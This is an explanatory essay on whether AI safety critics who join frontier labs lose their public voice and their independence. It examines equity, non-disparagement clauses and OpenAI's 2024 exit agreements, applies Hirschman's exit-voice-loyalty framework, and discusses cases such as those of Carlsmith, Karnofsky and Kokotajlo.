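# Public criticism and independent expert testimony when AI safety critics join frontier labs

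## The question, and how silence can be recognised

A frontier lab is a company that builds the most capable general AI models of its day. The usual examples are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The August 2024 revision of *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), a guide from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, also listed Meta among the leaders and Mistral and xAI as contenders.

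Many people who work at frontier AI labs believe the technology could cause a catastrophe, even human extinction. Evan Hubinger leads work at Anthropic on alignment science, the effort to make AI systems reliably do what people intend. He puts the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10 per cent, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*. Some lab employees had written about the danger for years before they were hired. People disagree about whether the public loses critics and independent expert witnesses when such people join labs, and about what keeps them quiet if it does.

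A reporter who wants to check a company's safety claim needs someone who understands the claim and will answer on the record. A legislative committee needs a witness with the same competence, and also needs to know that the witness has no financial stake in the outcome. An independent expert is a technically qualified person with no current pay, equity or silence agreement from a frontier lab. Anyone who joins a lab loses that status on the first day, even if she keeps criticising freely. Whether she does keep criticising is a question of fact, and much harder to settle. The loss of independence can also outlast the job. 80,000 Hours warns that governments and third-party evaluators may hesitate over a candidate who has worked at a lab, especially one who still has a financial stake in it.

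People who are worried about AI mostly take these jobs for the work. A safety researcher inside a lab has stronger models, more computing power, more information and often better collaborators than she would have outside, and the same guide says that some safety roles there are probably among the most useful anywhere. It also says that most jobs at the labs speed up the building of dangerous systems, and calls this the main reason to stay away. Limits on what the new employee can say in public are a secondary drawback in both arguments.

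### What can keep a person quiet

Several different things can stand between a lab employee and a public criticism, and they block different kinds of speech.

- A confidentiality duty is a contractual or legal duty not to reveal an employer's non-public information. It usually outlasts the job.
- A non-disparagement agreement is a promise not to criticise a company, even with facts that are true and already public. Until May 2024 OpenAI used financial incentives to get departing employees to sign one.
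- Equity is part-ownership of the company, or a right to part of its profits, that an employee receives as pay. If her criticism hurts the company, it also costs her money.
- Loyalty is attachment to colleagues, to the employer or to its stated mission. The economist Albert Hirschman set it beside "exit" (leaving) and "voice" (complaining) as something that affects both.
- Fear of dismissal covers the lesser penalties as well, such as exclusion from meetings or the loss of interesting projects.
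- An honest change of mind leaves nothing to suppress. The person has learned something, or come to weigh it differently, and no longer holds the criticism.

A confidentiality duty restricts specific criticism, which reports particular events, decisions or documents. It does not restrict general judgements or worries, such as the view that the industry is moving too fast. An employee may therefore be free to say that AI could end the human race but not to explain why her employer released a particular model when it did. General alarm also does not always embarrass a lab. Sceptics have long suspected that talk of extinction makes the products sound powerful, so even frequent alarming speech by employees is weak evidence that they can criticise their employers.

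Companies typically promise new employees a block of shares that "vests", meaning the employee earns it gradually, commonly over four years with nothing in the first twelve months. An employee granted 4,800 shares on those terms owns 1,200 after one year and earns 100 more each month. If she resigns after eighteen months, she keeps 1,800 and forfeits the other 3,000. The unvested shares give her a reason to stay, and 80,000 Hours reports that some people stay longer than they think they should because of such pay, hence the phrase "golden handcuffs". She ordinarily keeps her vested shares when she leaves, so she still has a financial stake in the company. If the company can cancel those shares or take them back, which is called a clawback, it can use that power to influence what former employees say.

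### Two people who moved to Anthropic

Joe Carlsmith spent almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on AI risk, where he led a team that investigated how dangerous and how near advanced AI might be. Among other things, the team wanted readers who distrusted the organisation to be able to follow its reasoning and point out mistakes. Carlsmith therefore produced the kind of public analysis at issue here. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) announced that he would join Anthropic in mid-November to help write the document that describes how Claude, the company's AI model, should think and behave.

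Carlsmith had negotiated over his freedom to write before accepting the job. Anthropic must approve public writing that is specifically about his work there. He may write as he likes about everything else, including AI, if he makes clear that he speaks only for himself, though he intends to keep the company's communications staff informally updated about his AI-related plans. He named pressures that these terms do not remove: social pressure, confidential information, a full calendar, and readers treating a lab employee's opinions differently, which can discourage the employee from offering any. If he was writing less than he wanted to, he would consider that a strong reason to leave.

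In the announcement, he put the probability that this technology destroys humanity's future in double digits, said that neither Anthropic nor anyone else has an adequate plan for building superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human), and wrote that a wiser world would not allow any company to try. Few outside critics go much further. But he wrote the announcement between the two jobs and showed it to both employers' communications staff before publishing, so it is good evidence of the terms he obtained and little evidence of how they will hold up over years. The approval rule also covers the part of Anthropic's work that he will soon know better than almost any outsider.

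A reader objected that someone in that role should refuse equity. Carlsmith conceded that the conflict of interest was real. He said he would accept the equity for now, partly because he could give much of it away and partly for ordinary reasons such as security and family, and would keep the decision under review.

Holden Karnofsky's case is more complicated. He co-founded Open Philanthropy, sat on OpenAI's board from 2017 to 2021, and was a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, where he wrote about the labs' voluntary safety commitments, according to the Berkman Klein Center's profile, *Holden Karnofsky*. He was a funder and commentator more than a critic. In January 2025 he joined Anthropic to work on its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing the risks of powerful models. Anthropic did not announce the appointment. *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei's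 husband* (Mathews and Goldman, 2025) made it widely known the following month. Amodei, his wife, is also a co-founder of the company, which was then worth about $60 billion. By September 2026, Nolan wrote, Anthropic was reportedly preparing to go public at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion.

Karnofsky spoke at length about these issues in *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, an 80,000 Hours interview recorded in July 2025. He said that non-profit groups mainly offer neutrality, and that his marriage left him with none. He rated humanity's handling of AI close to zero out of ten, but was more careful about named companies. He had opinions about what happened at OpenAI and did not want to go into them. He mostly abstained on whether Anthropic argues loudly enough for strong regulation, and left the matter to its policy team. His reason was that a public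 demand does not predictably make a policy more likely. He thought that if Anthropic had come out for a licensing regime, it would have lost credibility without getting the regime adopted.

That reason can also keep people quiet, even without a contract or threat. Carlsmith similarly wrote in a footnote that Anthropic's warnings are unusually credible and that the company should therefore use them wisely. Someone who thinks this way will hold back some criticisms she believes are true. An outsider might do the same, but an employee's sense of when to speak may come to match what suits her employer without her noticing.

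### Three positions

The argument that joining a lab removes critics does not depend on secret contracts. Carlsmith set out most of it fairly, though he did not find it decisive. Employment can restrict or distort what a person tells the public, and her new colleagues can change her views. Her appointment also looks like an endorsement, which encourages trust that the lab may not have earned. When much of a small field works for one company, even researchers who never took a job there may become less willing to criticise it. Some who hold this position add that the most important task is to restrain the labs, and that employees are badly placed to do so because their employers have every incentive to resist.

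The opposing view is that insiders learn things outsiders cannot, and that people listen when insiders speak. Karnofsky listed informing the world among the ways a lab can reduce risk, since a company can see how its own models behave in testing and in use and can publish what it sees. He added that politicians sometimes want a company's view of how a rule would affect the economy, although they tend to regard non-profits as more neutral. The events of September 2026 lend some support to the view that people listen to insiders. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had trained models at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, and Senator Bernie Sanders responded by promising legislation to pause AI development, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic researcher resigns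 with warning about dangers of AI development* (2026), an Associated Press report. *Anthropic Researcher’s Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a surge of public attention, to which the labs' own chief executives then added by calling for a slowdown. An academic would be unlikely to get the same hearing for the same words. But Coxon got it by resigning, so his case is better evidence about people who leave labs than about people who stay.

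Readers of Carlsmith's post disagreed about whether a warning from a current employee would carry more weight if she stood to lose money by it. One thought it could inside a company, where colleagues hold the same shares and know what a delay would cost them. But he thought the general public cannot tell what is in a lab's interest and often takes talk of extinction for marketing, so someone speaking to the public does better to have no stake.

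A third view is that outsiders can fill the gap. Government institutes, non-profit research groups and universities employ far more people on AI risk than they used to, and 80,000 Hours presents them as real alternatives to a lab. Benton acted on a similar view when he left Anthropic for METR, which assesses AI systems independently. But in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026), he warned that as long as the frontier is invisible to everyone outside the companies, a lab could lose control of its systems without the public ever knowing. Independent experts can therefore substitute for insiders only if they are allowed to see what the labs are doing.

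One could hold parts of all three views. Most of the disagreement is about how much an employee learns that an outsider could not, and how much of it she can disclose.

### Telling silence from agreement

Suppose a researcher published twenty critical articles about the labs in the five years before she joined one, and two in the five years after. She may have come to agree with her employer. She may have no time to write, her contract or manager may restrict what she publishes, or she may think that raising a concern in the right meeting achieves more than an article. Any of these could explain the drop, so we can't tell from the number of articles alone which one did.

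An exchange under Carlsmith's post shows how easily an observer can misread a missing signature. Several employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have signed the Statement on Superintelligence, a public call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it is safe and strong public support for it. When a reader asked Carlsmith why he had not signed, he answered that he had got stuck on the condition about public support, wanted to think it through and write about it, had not had the chance, and might still sign. An observer who had concluded from the missing signature that he was silenced, or that he was content, would have been wrong.

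No one can observe what a person would have said had she stayed outside the lab. Comparing employees with outsiders is a poor substitute, because people choose where they work. Carlsmith, for example, said he felt more comfortable joining Anthropic than some of its competitors because he thought better of its attitude to safety. If those who join a lab were already less critical of it, they will sound less critical than outsiders even if the job has no effect on them.

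A change of mind is the hardest cause to distinguish from the others. 80,000 Hours interviewed people who warned that a lab's staff can change a newcomer's opinions through social influence alone, but it noted that colleagues may also change them with good arguments. The third version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2026, dropped many earlier commitments, including one not to go ahead where doing so would be dangerous. According to *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commentary on the change, Karnofsky had argued for it and considers the old strategy of specific commitments a mistake. He defended the new version under his own name in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, and expected that some readers would be upset. His public statements fit both a suspicious and a charitable reading. A suspicious reader could point out that he once explained the principles behind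 such commitments and now works for the company that wanted to drop some of them. In his defence, others could say that he learned the policy's faults over a year of working on it, that he gave his reasons openly, and that his family's stake in Anthropic predates his job.

Asking people about their own motives helps only a little. An Anthropic employee commented under Carlsmith's post that the value of his equity hardly affects him when he argues internally for expensive safety measures, and that he worries more about the influence of his social circle, his secure and prestigious job, and the pleasure of being in the know. Another reader replied that failing to notice an influence is not good evidence of its absence, and the employee agreed that this was a risk.

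Contracts, company policies and dated public writing are better evidence. Contracts and policies establish what a person could not say, although they cannot show that she had anything to say. Dated writing gives a baseline. Carlsmith published his main views on AI risk before he joined, so readers can check later whether those views change and whether he explains why. That comparison needs a control group of similar people who stayed outside, because opinion shifts across the whole field. By September 2026 the labs' chief executives were calling for a slower pace, so an employee who sounded bolder that month than a year earlier may only have shifted with the rest of the field.

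What people say after a restraint ends, when a company releases them from an agreement or they leave, is more telling. If they then report things they had kept back, their silence was not agreement. A gap between what people say in private and in public is informative for the same reason, and Coxon claimed to have seen one. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic researcher quits over 'irresponsible' AI race* quotes him as saying that executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press, while he hears the same people express fear in private. This is one man's account, and he named nobody. It is also complicated by Nolan's report that two of Coxon's former colleagues, Hubinger and Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic research team, publicly confirmed some of his claims while still employed. Marks added that more senior employees were more concerned. But both spoke after Coxon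 had drawn attention to the issue, and they spoke about the general danger, which a confidentiality duty hardly covers.

Researchers can count how many former employees speak, how many qualified people have no tie to a lab, and whom committees and reporters call on, without knowing why anyone kept quiet. In other industries, they can also compare what workers said where the rules on silence agreements changed for some and not for others, which isn't possible with the AI labs' small, self-selected staffs.

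## Exit, voice and loyalty applied to lab employees

Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) explains what people do when a firm, party or state they depend on gets worse. They can leave, which he called exit, as when a customer buys elsewhere or a member resigns. They can also use voice, which means trying to change the organisation by complaining, petitioning or protesting, whether to a manager or to the public. Either response can warn the people in charge that something is wrong. Economists had mostly studied exit and political scientists had mostly studied voice, and Hirschman wanted to know how the two affect each other.

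### How easy exit weakens voice

Hirschman started from the Nigerian railway, which performed badly although lorries competed with it for freight, including groundnuts hauled from the far north to the ports. He argued that the government covered the railway's losses, so its managers were not much alarmed when customers left. The customers who left were also the ones who cared most about good service, and they would have complained hardest if there had been no lorries. He saw the same pattern in American public schools, where the parents who care most about education are the first to move their children to private schools, so the public schools lose the parents most likely to fight for improvement.

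The threat of exit gives voice much of its force, because a manager can ignore a complaint from someone who can never leave. Hirschman thought voice works best when exit is possible but not too easy. This rule has exceptions. He later wrote that during the collapse of East Germany in 1989, people fleeing the country and people protesting in its streets helped each other, because the departures discredited the regime and encouraged those who stayed to speak.

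In Hirschman's account, loyalty delays exit. A loyal member stays longer than her interests alone would justify and uses that time to push for change, since she expects to live with the result. But loyalty can also reduce voice. Some members are so attached that they fail to notice the organisation's decline, and an organisation can cultivate attachment to discourage both complaint and departure.

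Hirschman argued that no one can completely exit an organisation that produces a public harm. A customer who switches brands of toothpaste has finished with the old one, but a parent who moves her child to a private school still lives among the pupils the public school educates, and its failings still affect her. The choice is therefore between using voice inside the organisation and using it from outside after leaving. A researcher who believes that her lab could help cause human extinction faces this choice, because resigning does not protect her from the outcome.

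An employee who stays to prevent a disaster may find it harder to leave as things get worse, because every sign that the disaster is closer strengthens her reason for staying. Hirschman saw that this reasoning could be convenient, since it lets an opportunist regard himself as a secret martyr, but he did not dismiss it.

Hirschman illustrated the danger of dissenting from inside with the American officials who privately opposed the Vietnam War but rarely resigned over it in public. He drew on *How Could Vietnam Happen?* (Thomson, 1968), in which a former insider described how the government tamed its dissenters by making them feel at home. Once George Ball, the under secretary of state, began to express doubts, his colleagues encouraged him to act as the in-house devil's advocate and periodically asked him to make his case. Ball could feel that he had fought for what was right, the others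 could feel that they had heard the opposing view, and the escalation continued. Hirschman explained that this role weakens a dissenter because colleagues know in advance what he will say and discount it, and because by accepting it he gives up his strongest weapon, the threat to resign in protest.

A lab that employs well-known safety critics can do the same without intending to. But Thomson conceded that the escalation might have come faster if Ball had kept quiet or left earlier.

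### Four choices

Exit and voice are "not mutually exclusive" (Hirschman, 2008, *Exit and voice*), so a lab employee with a serious criticism can stay silently, stay and speak, leave silently, or leave and speak. "Speak" here means speaking publicly. An employee who argues only with her managers counts as silent, although Hirschman would call this voice.

The numbers below are invented and measure everything an imaginary researcher cares about on a single scale, to show how her best choice changes with the terms of her job.

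- Her earned equity is worth 40.
- Safety work inside the lab is worth 10 to her, and the best job outside the labs is worth 4.
- Making her criticism public is worth 12.
- Speaking costs her 15 if she is still employed, through lost standing and the risk of dismissal. After leaving it costs 3.

If she keeps the equity whatever she does, staying without speaking gives her 40 + 10 = 50, and staying and speaking gives 50 + 12 − 15 = 47. Leaving without speaking gives 44, and leaving and speaking gives 44 + 12 − 3 = 53, so she leaves and speaks.

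| Choice | Equity is hers outright | Leavers lose earned equity if they speak | Another 20 has yet to vest | A rival lab offers a job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay silent | 50 | 50 | **70** | 50 |
| Stay and speak | 47 | 47 | 62 | 47 |
| Leave silently | 44 | 44 | 44 | **65** |
| Leave and speak | **53** | 13 | 53 | 53 |

The earned equity does not affect her decision in the first column, because she gets 40 under all four choices. In the second column, the lab can cancel it if she criticises the company after leaving. This lowers the value of leaving and speaking, her best choice in the first column, from 53 to 13, so she stays and says nothing. If she had to leave for some other reason, such as a move abroad, she would leave silently unless speaking were worth more than 43 points to her. The condition also makes dismissal more frightening to an employee who speaks, since it would then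 apply to her, but the table omits this effect.

Unvested equity, by contrast, keeps her silent only until most of it vests. The third column adds 20 points that she receives only if she stays, and it assumes that speaking while employed carries a one-in-four chance of losing them. She again stays silent at first, but the amount at stake shrinks as the shares vest. Once fewer than 3 points remain, her best choice is again to leave and speak. A lab can keep delaying her departure by granting new shares every year.

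In the last column, a rival lab offers her equally good safety work and a signing grant worth 15, but would withdraw the offer if she criticised the industry in public. She leaves silently for the rival. As with the railway, a critic who has an alternative leaves instead of speaking up. An outside offer could also have the opposite effect. Suppose her employer matched the grant to keep her and, knowing that she could leave, treated her public criticism more gently, reducing her loss from speaking from 15 to 5. Staying and speaking would then be worth 72, more than any alternative.

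Loyalty changes the scores in the first column. If fondness for her team takes 5 points off leaving, the score for leaving and speaking falls to 48, and she stays silent, which scores 50. If she also believes the lab will listen, which adds 4 points to speaking while employed, staying and speaking rises to 51 and she chooses it. So the same attachment can lead to silence or criticism, depending on whether she expects the lab to listen.

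The example treats the lab's policy as fixed. Gehlbach's *A Formal Model of Exit and Voice* presents a game in which leaders can prevent members from leaving by choosing a policy the members prefer. Leaving and voice both have drawbacks, but voice gives members a share of what everyone gains when nobody leaves. On this view, a valuable researcher can sometimes get a safer policy by being ready to go. But a lab can also keep her by paying her more, without changing the policy.

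### Where the theory strains

In Hirschman's account, customers usually leave a firm for another that might be better, and the lost business alerts the first firm to a problem. An employee who moves between frontier labs may find much the same practices at both. If OpenAI loses a worried researcher to Anthropic, Anthropic loses one to Google DeepMind, and Google DeepMind loses one to OpenAI, each company has as many worried researchers as before and none has a reason to change. Hirschman described a similar problem among consumers, who can keep switching between equally bad competitors instead of joining forces to demand something better.

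Moving to a rival lab is still sometimes a protest. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly because they disagreed with it about how to develop AI, and Carlsmith preferred Anthropic to its competitors because he trusted its attitude to safety. But Anthropic's founding also added another company to the race, so leaving for a rival can be a protest against one company and also add to the danger. The researcher also usually still has an employer, equity and a confidentiality duty, so the public does not regain an independent expert.

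The object of loyalty is also less clear than in the book, where a member is attached to her organisation. Many safety researchers are attached to the mission of getting humanity safely through the arrival of advanced AI, and they see their employer as a means to it. This can make leaving easier, because a researcher who concludes that her lab is harming the mission can resign out of loyalty to the mission, as Coxon seems to have done. But where staff believe that the mission requires their own lab to stay at the front, criticism that damages the lab looks like damage to the cause. Colleagues can then disapprove of it on moral grounds, which gives the lab an influence over its critics that a company asking only for hard work in return for pay does not have.

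The value of speaking depends on what the speaker may reveal. A railway passenger can freely tell a newspaper that the train was late, but a lab employee who saw her company shorten a safety test usually cannot mention it, even after she resigns. In the invented example, suppose her confidentiality duty limits her to general warnings worth 5 points, when the full story would be worth 12. Leaving and speaking then falls to 46 points, below the 50 for staying silent, even though no one has threatened her equity. Her knowledge of the lab also dates from when she left, so in a fast-moving field it soon counts for less. In describing the choice between voice inside and voice outside, Hirschman assumed that people who leave take most of what they know with them.

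It is also unclear from the theory how hard leaving should be. According to *Taking Voice Seriously*, an article on Hirschman's legacy, leaders respond to dissatisfied members when leaving is easy and also when it is impossible, since people who are stuck have reason to organise. They respond less when leaving is possible but difficult. Lab employees appear to be in this middle position, because they can resign any day but may lose a great deal of unvested equity. If the article is right, labs that made leaving easier would have to listen more closely to their staff. Hirschman's argument about schools and railways suggests that they would lose their best critics sooner. Both could happen, and the theory does not settle which effect would be larger.

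In a later essay that reuses the book's title, *Exit, Voice and Loyalty*, Hirschman accepted that he had treated exit as having almost no drawbacks and voice as a burden. Leaving can be hard for reasons unconnected with loyalty, and people sometimes find taking part in a struggle rewarding in itself. This helps explain cases that are puzzling under the four-choice example, such as Daniel Kokotajlo's refusal to sign OpenAI's exit agreement in 2024, although he expected to lose his vested equity. But anyone can explain such a choice afterwards by assigning more points to speaking, so the theory is a poor guide to how many people will make it.

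### What AI workers have done, and say they would do

The fullest application of these ideas to AI, Belfield's *Activism by the AI Community* (2020), predates most of the movement from the safety field into the labs. It surveyed campaigns from 2013 to 2019 and drew on later work about organised labour that builds on Hirschman's idea of voice. Belfield explained that workers have bargaining power when they can harm the other side by refusing to agree and can withstand the harm to themselves. AI researchers were well placed in both respects. They were scarce, and some with little or no industry experience earned $300,000 to $500,000 a year. Belfield quoted Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, advising researchers who disliked a company's plans to "vote with their feet".

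The clearest success in the survey is the employee protest against Project Maven, Google's contract with the US Department of Defense. The contract became public in March 2018, about 3,000 employees signed a letter against it in April, and Google announced in June that it would not renew it. Outsiders also threatened withdrawal. Fifty signatories promised to boycott all collaboration with KAIST, a South Korean university, because they believed one of its centres was developing autonomous weapons with an arms company. KAIST soon clarified that it would not work on such weapons. Employees of other technology companies protested against contracts with American immigration agencies, with less obvious success.

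Project Maven was a favourable case for voice. The employees asked Google to cancel one contract and adopt a policy against building warfare technology, a public controversy was already under way, and the company's main business did not depend on military work. A frontier lab can allow a worried researcher more time for testing without giving up much, but it is very unlikely to agree to stop building more capable models, which is what some of the most worried people want. Some Google employees also saw limits to protest. Belfield quoted two who were anonymously organising against a censored search engine for China and warned that staff protests could not be the only safeguard against unethical decisions.

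Belfield also treated AI researchers as an "epistemic community", a network of experts with recognised authority and shared beliefs and aims. Nuclear strategists formed such a community before the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. These communities persuade governments more easily when they have access to decision-makers, credibility and a common position. Belfield expected AI researchers to keep their access and thought their credibility unlikely to change much, but left open whether they would stay united. Hiring by the labs gives some members of the community more knowledge and better access to decisions, but it also gives governments a reason to ask who pays them. Members are also more likely to disagree once some of them have employers to defend.

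A survey of machine-learning researchers gives a rough idea of which forms of protest people prefer. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* presented them with military uses of AI, including lethal autonomous weapons, which select and kill targets without a human decision. Of the 306 researchers asked about these weapons, 225 opposed others working on them. The shares of those 225 who said they would take each step, as *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) reported them, were:

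| Response to a decision to work on such weapons | Share of opponents |
|---|---|
| Avoid working on the project | 75% |
| Tell a superior involved in the decision | 69% |
| Sign a petition | 61% |
| Join a public protest | 40% |
| Speak out anonymously to the media or online | 34% |
| Speak out publicly to the media or online | 34% |
| Do nothing | 1% |

Almost everyone said they would do something, and the most popular response was a small exit within the organisation. About twice as many would complain to a superior as would speak to the media. Anonymity made no difference to people's willingness to speak out, which suggests that fear of punishment was not the main obstacle. Some may have doubted that they could stay anonymous, or thought that an unnamed critic achieves little, but others may simply believe that a disagreement at work belongs inside the organisation. These answers came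 from researchers in general about a hypothetical case, and few of them had a lab's equity or secrets to consider.

### Influence inside against criticism outside

The best argument for working inside a lab begins with timing, because a lab can decide within days whether to delay a release, repeat a test or restrict a dangerous ability, and outsiders usually learn of the decision too late to change it. A researcher in the meeting can object before the decision is made. She can also tell colleagues exactly what is wrong, while her confidentiality duty would force her to be vague in public. If she is hard to replace, her managers have a reason to listen to her that they do not have with an academic critic.

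If the most worried employees resign first, as the most demanding parents leave a school first, people who worry less will make the decisions. Hirschman argued that the more dangerous the course taken by governments with nuclear weapons, the more the world needs some sensible officials who lacked the courage to resign, so that they are still inside and influential when the crisis comes. The same argument could apply to a lab's safety staff, if one thinks the lab may one day have to decide whether to switch off a system it does not understand.

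The reply is that such a moment is easy to keep postponing. Thomson called this the effectiveness trap. An official doesn't object to a bad decision today because he wants to preserve his influence for a more important one, and the same reasoning applies the next time. Karnofsky may have been right that Anthropic would have used up credibility on a licensing regime without getting it. But the same argument can be made every time, and you can't tell from a single use whether it reflects sound judgement or habit.

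Outsiders also cannot check what an insider achieved. The objections she raises and the releases she delays are usually confidential, so a researcher who changed several decisions and one who changed none can make the same claims about their influence. Equity weakens her threat to leave, because her managers know how much money she would lose. She may persuade her own lab to run a better test, but she cannot persuade its competitors to do so, and a law that bound them all would need public support and competent witnesses.

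Project Maven suggests that pressure from inside and outside a company often works together. Employees could threaten Google's supply of talent, and publicity put its reputation with consumers at risk. It isn't clear that either would have succeeded alone. Informed critics outside a lab help a critic inside it, because she can warn her managers how outsiders will judge a decision. If enough of those outsiders take jobs at the labs, her arguments lose some of their force.

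Employees probably have more influence than outside critics on technical choices that require little sacrifice from a lab, but they have much less influence on whether to build the next model at all than on those choices. Even effective inside influence does not replace public testimony, because an objection made in a private meeting does not help a legislator decide how to regulate the labs. A researcher can guard against the effectiveness trap (staying quiet now to keep influence for later) by writing down, before she joins, what would make her leave. Carlsmith did this for his own freedom to write. Such a commitment is worth more if other people can see it, because otherwise the employee alone judges whether the conditions for leaving have been met.

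## The exit papers at OpenAI and other labs

The researcher in the four-choice example stays silent once her lab can cancel her earned equity over criticism. Until May 2024, people leaving OpenAI faced a harsher condition. Even if they stayed quiet, they could lose their equity unless they signed a promise never to criticise the company.

In May 2024, OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and his co-lead on long-term safety, Jan Leike, resigned. Leike at first said only "I resigned", and outsiders wondered why nobody who had left would explain anything. On 17 May, the same week, the Vox journalist Kelsey Piper reported in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* (2024) that she had seen the company's exit agreement. It barred former staff from criticising OpenAI for the rest of their lives and from admitting that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed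 and then spoke, could lose all their vested equity. On 22 May, Piper published the main documents in a second report for Vox.

### The letter and the release

The papers that OpenAI (2024) gave a resigning employee consisted of a letter and a contract. Diane Yoon, the vice-president of people, and Jason Kwon, then general counsel, signed the letter. In it they told the employee that she must sign "a release of claims agreement" within 60 days to keep her vested units, which were the form of equity OpenAI gave its staff. Such a release is ordinarily a promise not to sue over things that have already happened. The contract, called the General Release, included that promise and a good deal more. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, signed it for the company. Its main terms were these:

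- **Payment.** A contract normally requires each side to give something. All that OpenAI gave was permission for the employee to keep the units she had already earned.
- **Criticism.** She promised to make no "disparaging, defamatory, libelous, or derogatory statements" to anyone, in a manner reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation. The promise had no end date and no exception for true statements. It also protected OpenAI's officers, directors, affiliates and equity holders.
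- **Secrecy about the agreement.** She would keep its terms confidential "now and forever". She could tell her lawyer, accountant, tax adviser and immediate family, and was liable if any of them told someone else.
- **Confidential information.** She would not disclose any of the company's non-public information, a category that included its staffing, practices, contract provisions and "philosophies".
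- **Penalty.** If OpenAI established a breach, it could take back the equity and recover its legal fees. Disputes went to a private arbitrator in San Francisco instead of a court.

The agreement still let the employee give information to government agencies, comply with a court order and exercise labour rights that no contract can waive. If a court or agency ordered her to speak, she had to notify OpenAI's human resources department promptly. She also gave up any existing claim over retaliation for whistleblowing, except where the law forbade this.

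Piper's statement that departing employees could not even acknowledge the agreement goes slightly beyond this text, which covers the "terms" and the settlement amount but does not mention the agreement's existence. The practical difference is small, because a former employee who explained her silence by saying she had promised not to criticise OpenAI would have revealed a term. The secrecy clause also meant that outsiders could not tell whether a former employee who praised the company, or said nothing, had signed away the right to criticise it.

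Yoon's letter set a 60-day deadline, but the release became void if the employee did not sign it within seven days. When one employee asked for another week to have the papers reviewed, an OpenAI representative replied that the company required a signature within seven days. Another asked for two more weeks and was warned that not signing "could impact your equity". Vox reported that most former employees gave in. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer whom Piper consulted, called a threat to take back vested equity "egregious and unusual".

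### The powers in the holding company's papers

OpenAI's employees held their equity through a holding company, whose rules gave OpenAI the power it relied on in the letter. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, signed OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023), dated 10 April 2023, three times on its signature page, once for the managing company and twice on behalf of the members.

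Under Section 7.5(c), a departing member who did not deliver a general release within 60 days lost every unit, vested or not, with effect from the day she left, and had to return any payments she had received on them since then. The release had to be "in form and substance acceptable to the Company", which let OpenAI decide what terms were satisfactory. The published pages of the agreement require a release of claims but no promise of silence, so an employee who had read the agreement carefully when she joined could reasonably have expected to sign an ordinary waiver on leaving.

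Another section let OpenAI remove a member and cancel her units at its "sole and absolute discretion". Piper described this as a power over any employee whom the company dismissed, but under the text dismissal alone was a ground only for removing a member, not for cancelling her units. OpenAI could cancel them if it decided in good faith that her continued membership would be materially adverse to its interests, if it had "Cause", or on two technical grounds. The "materially adverse" ground is broad enough that a departing employee who planned to criticise the company might well have worried about it.

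Even without cancelling a member's units, OpenAI could make it hard for her to turn them into money. She could not transfer them without the company's consent. She could sell them in a tender offer, a sale in which approved buyers purchase shares in a private company, but OpenAI chose the participants, the price and the amount each could sell. It could also buy out a former employee's interest at any time for its fair market value. If a former employee's units were worth $1 million when OpenAI bought them and the company's value later rose fivefold, she would have received the $1 million but missed $4 million in gains.

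OpenAI threatened at least once to keep a former employee from selling his equity. Vox reported that after he declined the first agreement and hired a lawyer, the company stopped warning him that it could cancel his units and told him instead that people who did not sign would be ineligible for future tender offers. He would have kept his units but been unable to sell them while OpenAI stayed private.

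### Daniel Kokotajlo's refusal

Daniel Kokotajlo joined OpenAI in 2022 as a governance researcher and resigned in April 2024. He wrote that he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly around the time it built artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that is generally smarter than humans. He did not sign the exit papers.

TIME put the equity Kokotajlo risked at about $2 million, while the New York Times, in a story the NZ Herald republished, gave his own figure of roughly $1.7 million. In a LessWrong discussion of a proposal that funders reward him, he said the equity was probably at least 85 per cent of his family's net worth. At that share, and using the lower figure, the family would have had at most about $300,000 left.

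He said he refused to sign because he wanted to be able to criticise the company later. He did not yet know what he would want to say, and he was a little scared of media attention. He believed he was giving up money for an option he might never use. His case is unusual because a person with a specific accusation can weigh its importance against the money, but most people who leave without one have little reason to refuse to sign.

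Others in the discussion asked whether he could have done more good by keeping the money and giving it away. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, did not think so. He thought that people who had signed a non-disparagement agreement with a major lab should generally not hold leadership positions in AI safety, especially in policy, and that Kokotajlo had a decent chance of doing such work. If many people took that view, a secret agreement would limit the signer's later career as well as her freedom to speak, but only if others found out about it.

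Kokotajlo kept his equity. On 23 May, OpenAI promised not to cancel vested units whether or not the holder had signed the exit papers, and according to Wikipedia's *Daniel Kokotajlo (researcher)*, he confirmed that month that he still had his. He had resigned in April, so the 60 days had probably not run out when Piper's first report appeared. This would explain how he could believe he had given up the equity while OpenAI maintained that it had never cancelled anyone's units. In June he signed the Right to Warn letter, in which current and former lab employees asked for protection when raising concerns about AI.

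### Altman's account and the release of former staff

The day after Piper's first report, Altman wrote that OpenAI had never clawed back anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people refused to sign. He admitted that the old exit documents had contained a provision on cancelling equity, and said, "i did not know this was happening and i should have". Kwon told employees that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month earlier.

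The statement that OpenAI never clawed anything back may well be true, but it is weak evidence about the provision's effect, because a company rarely has to carry out a threat that persuades nearly everyone to sign.

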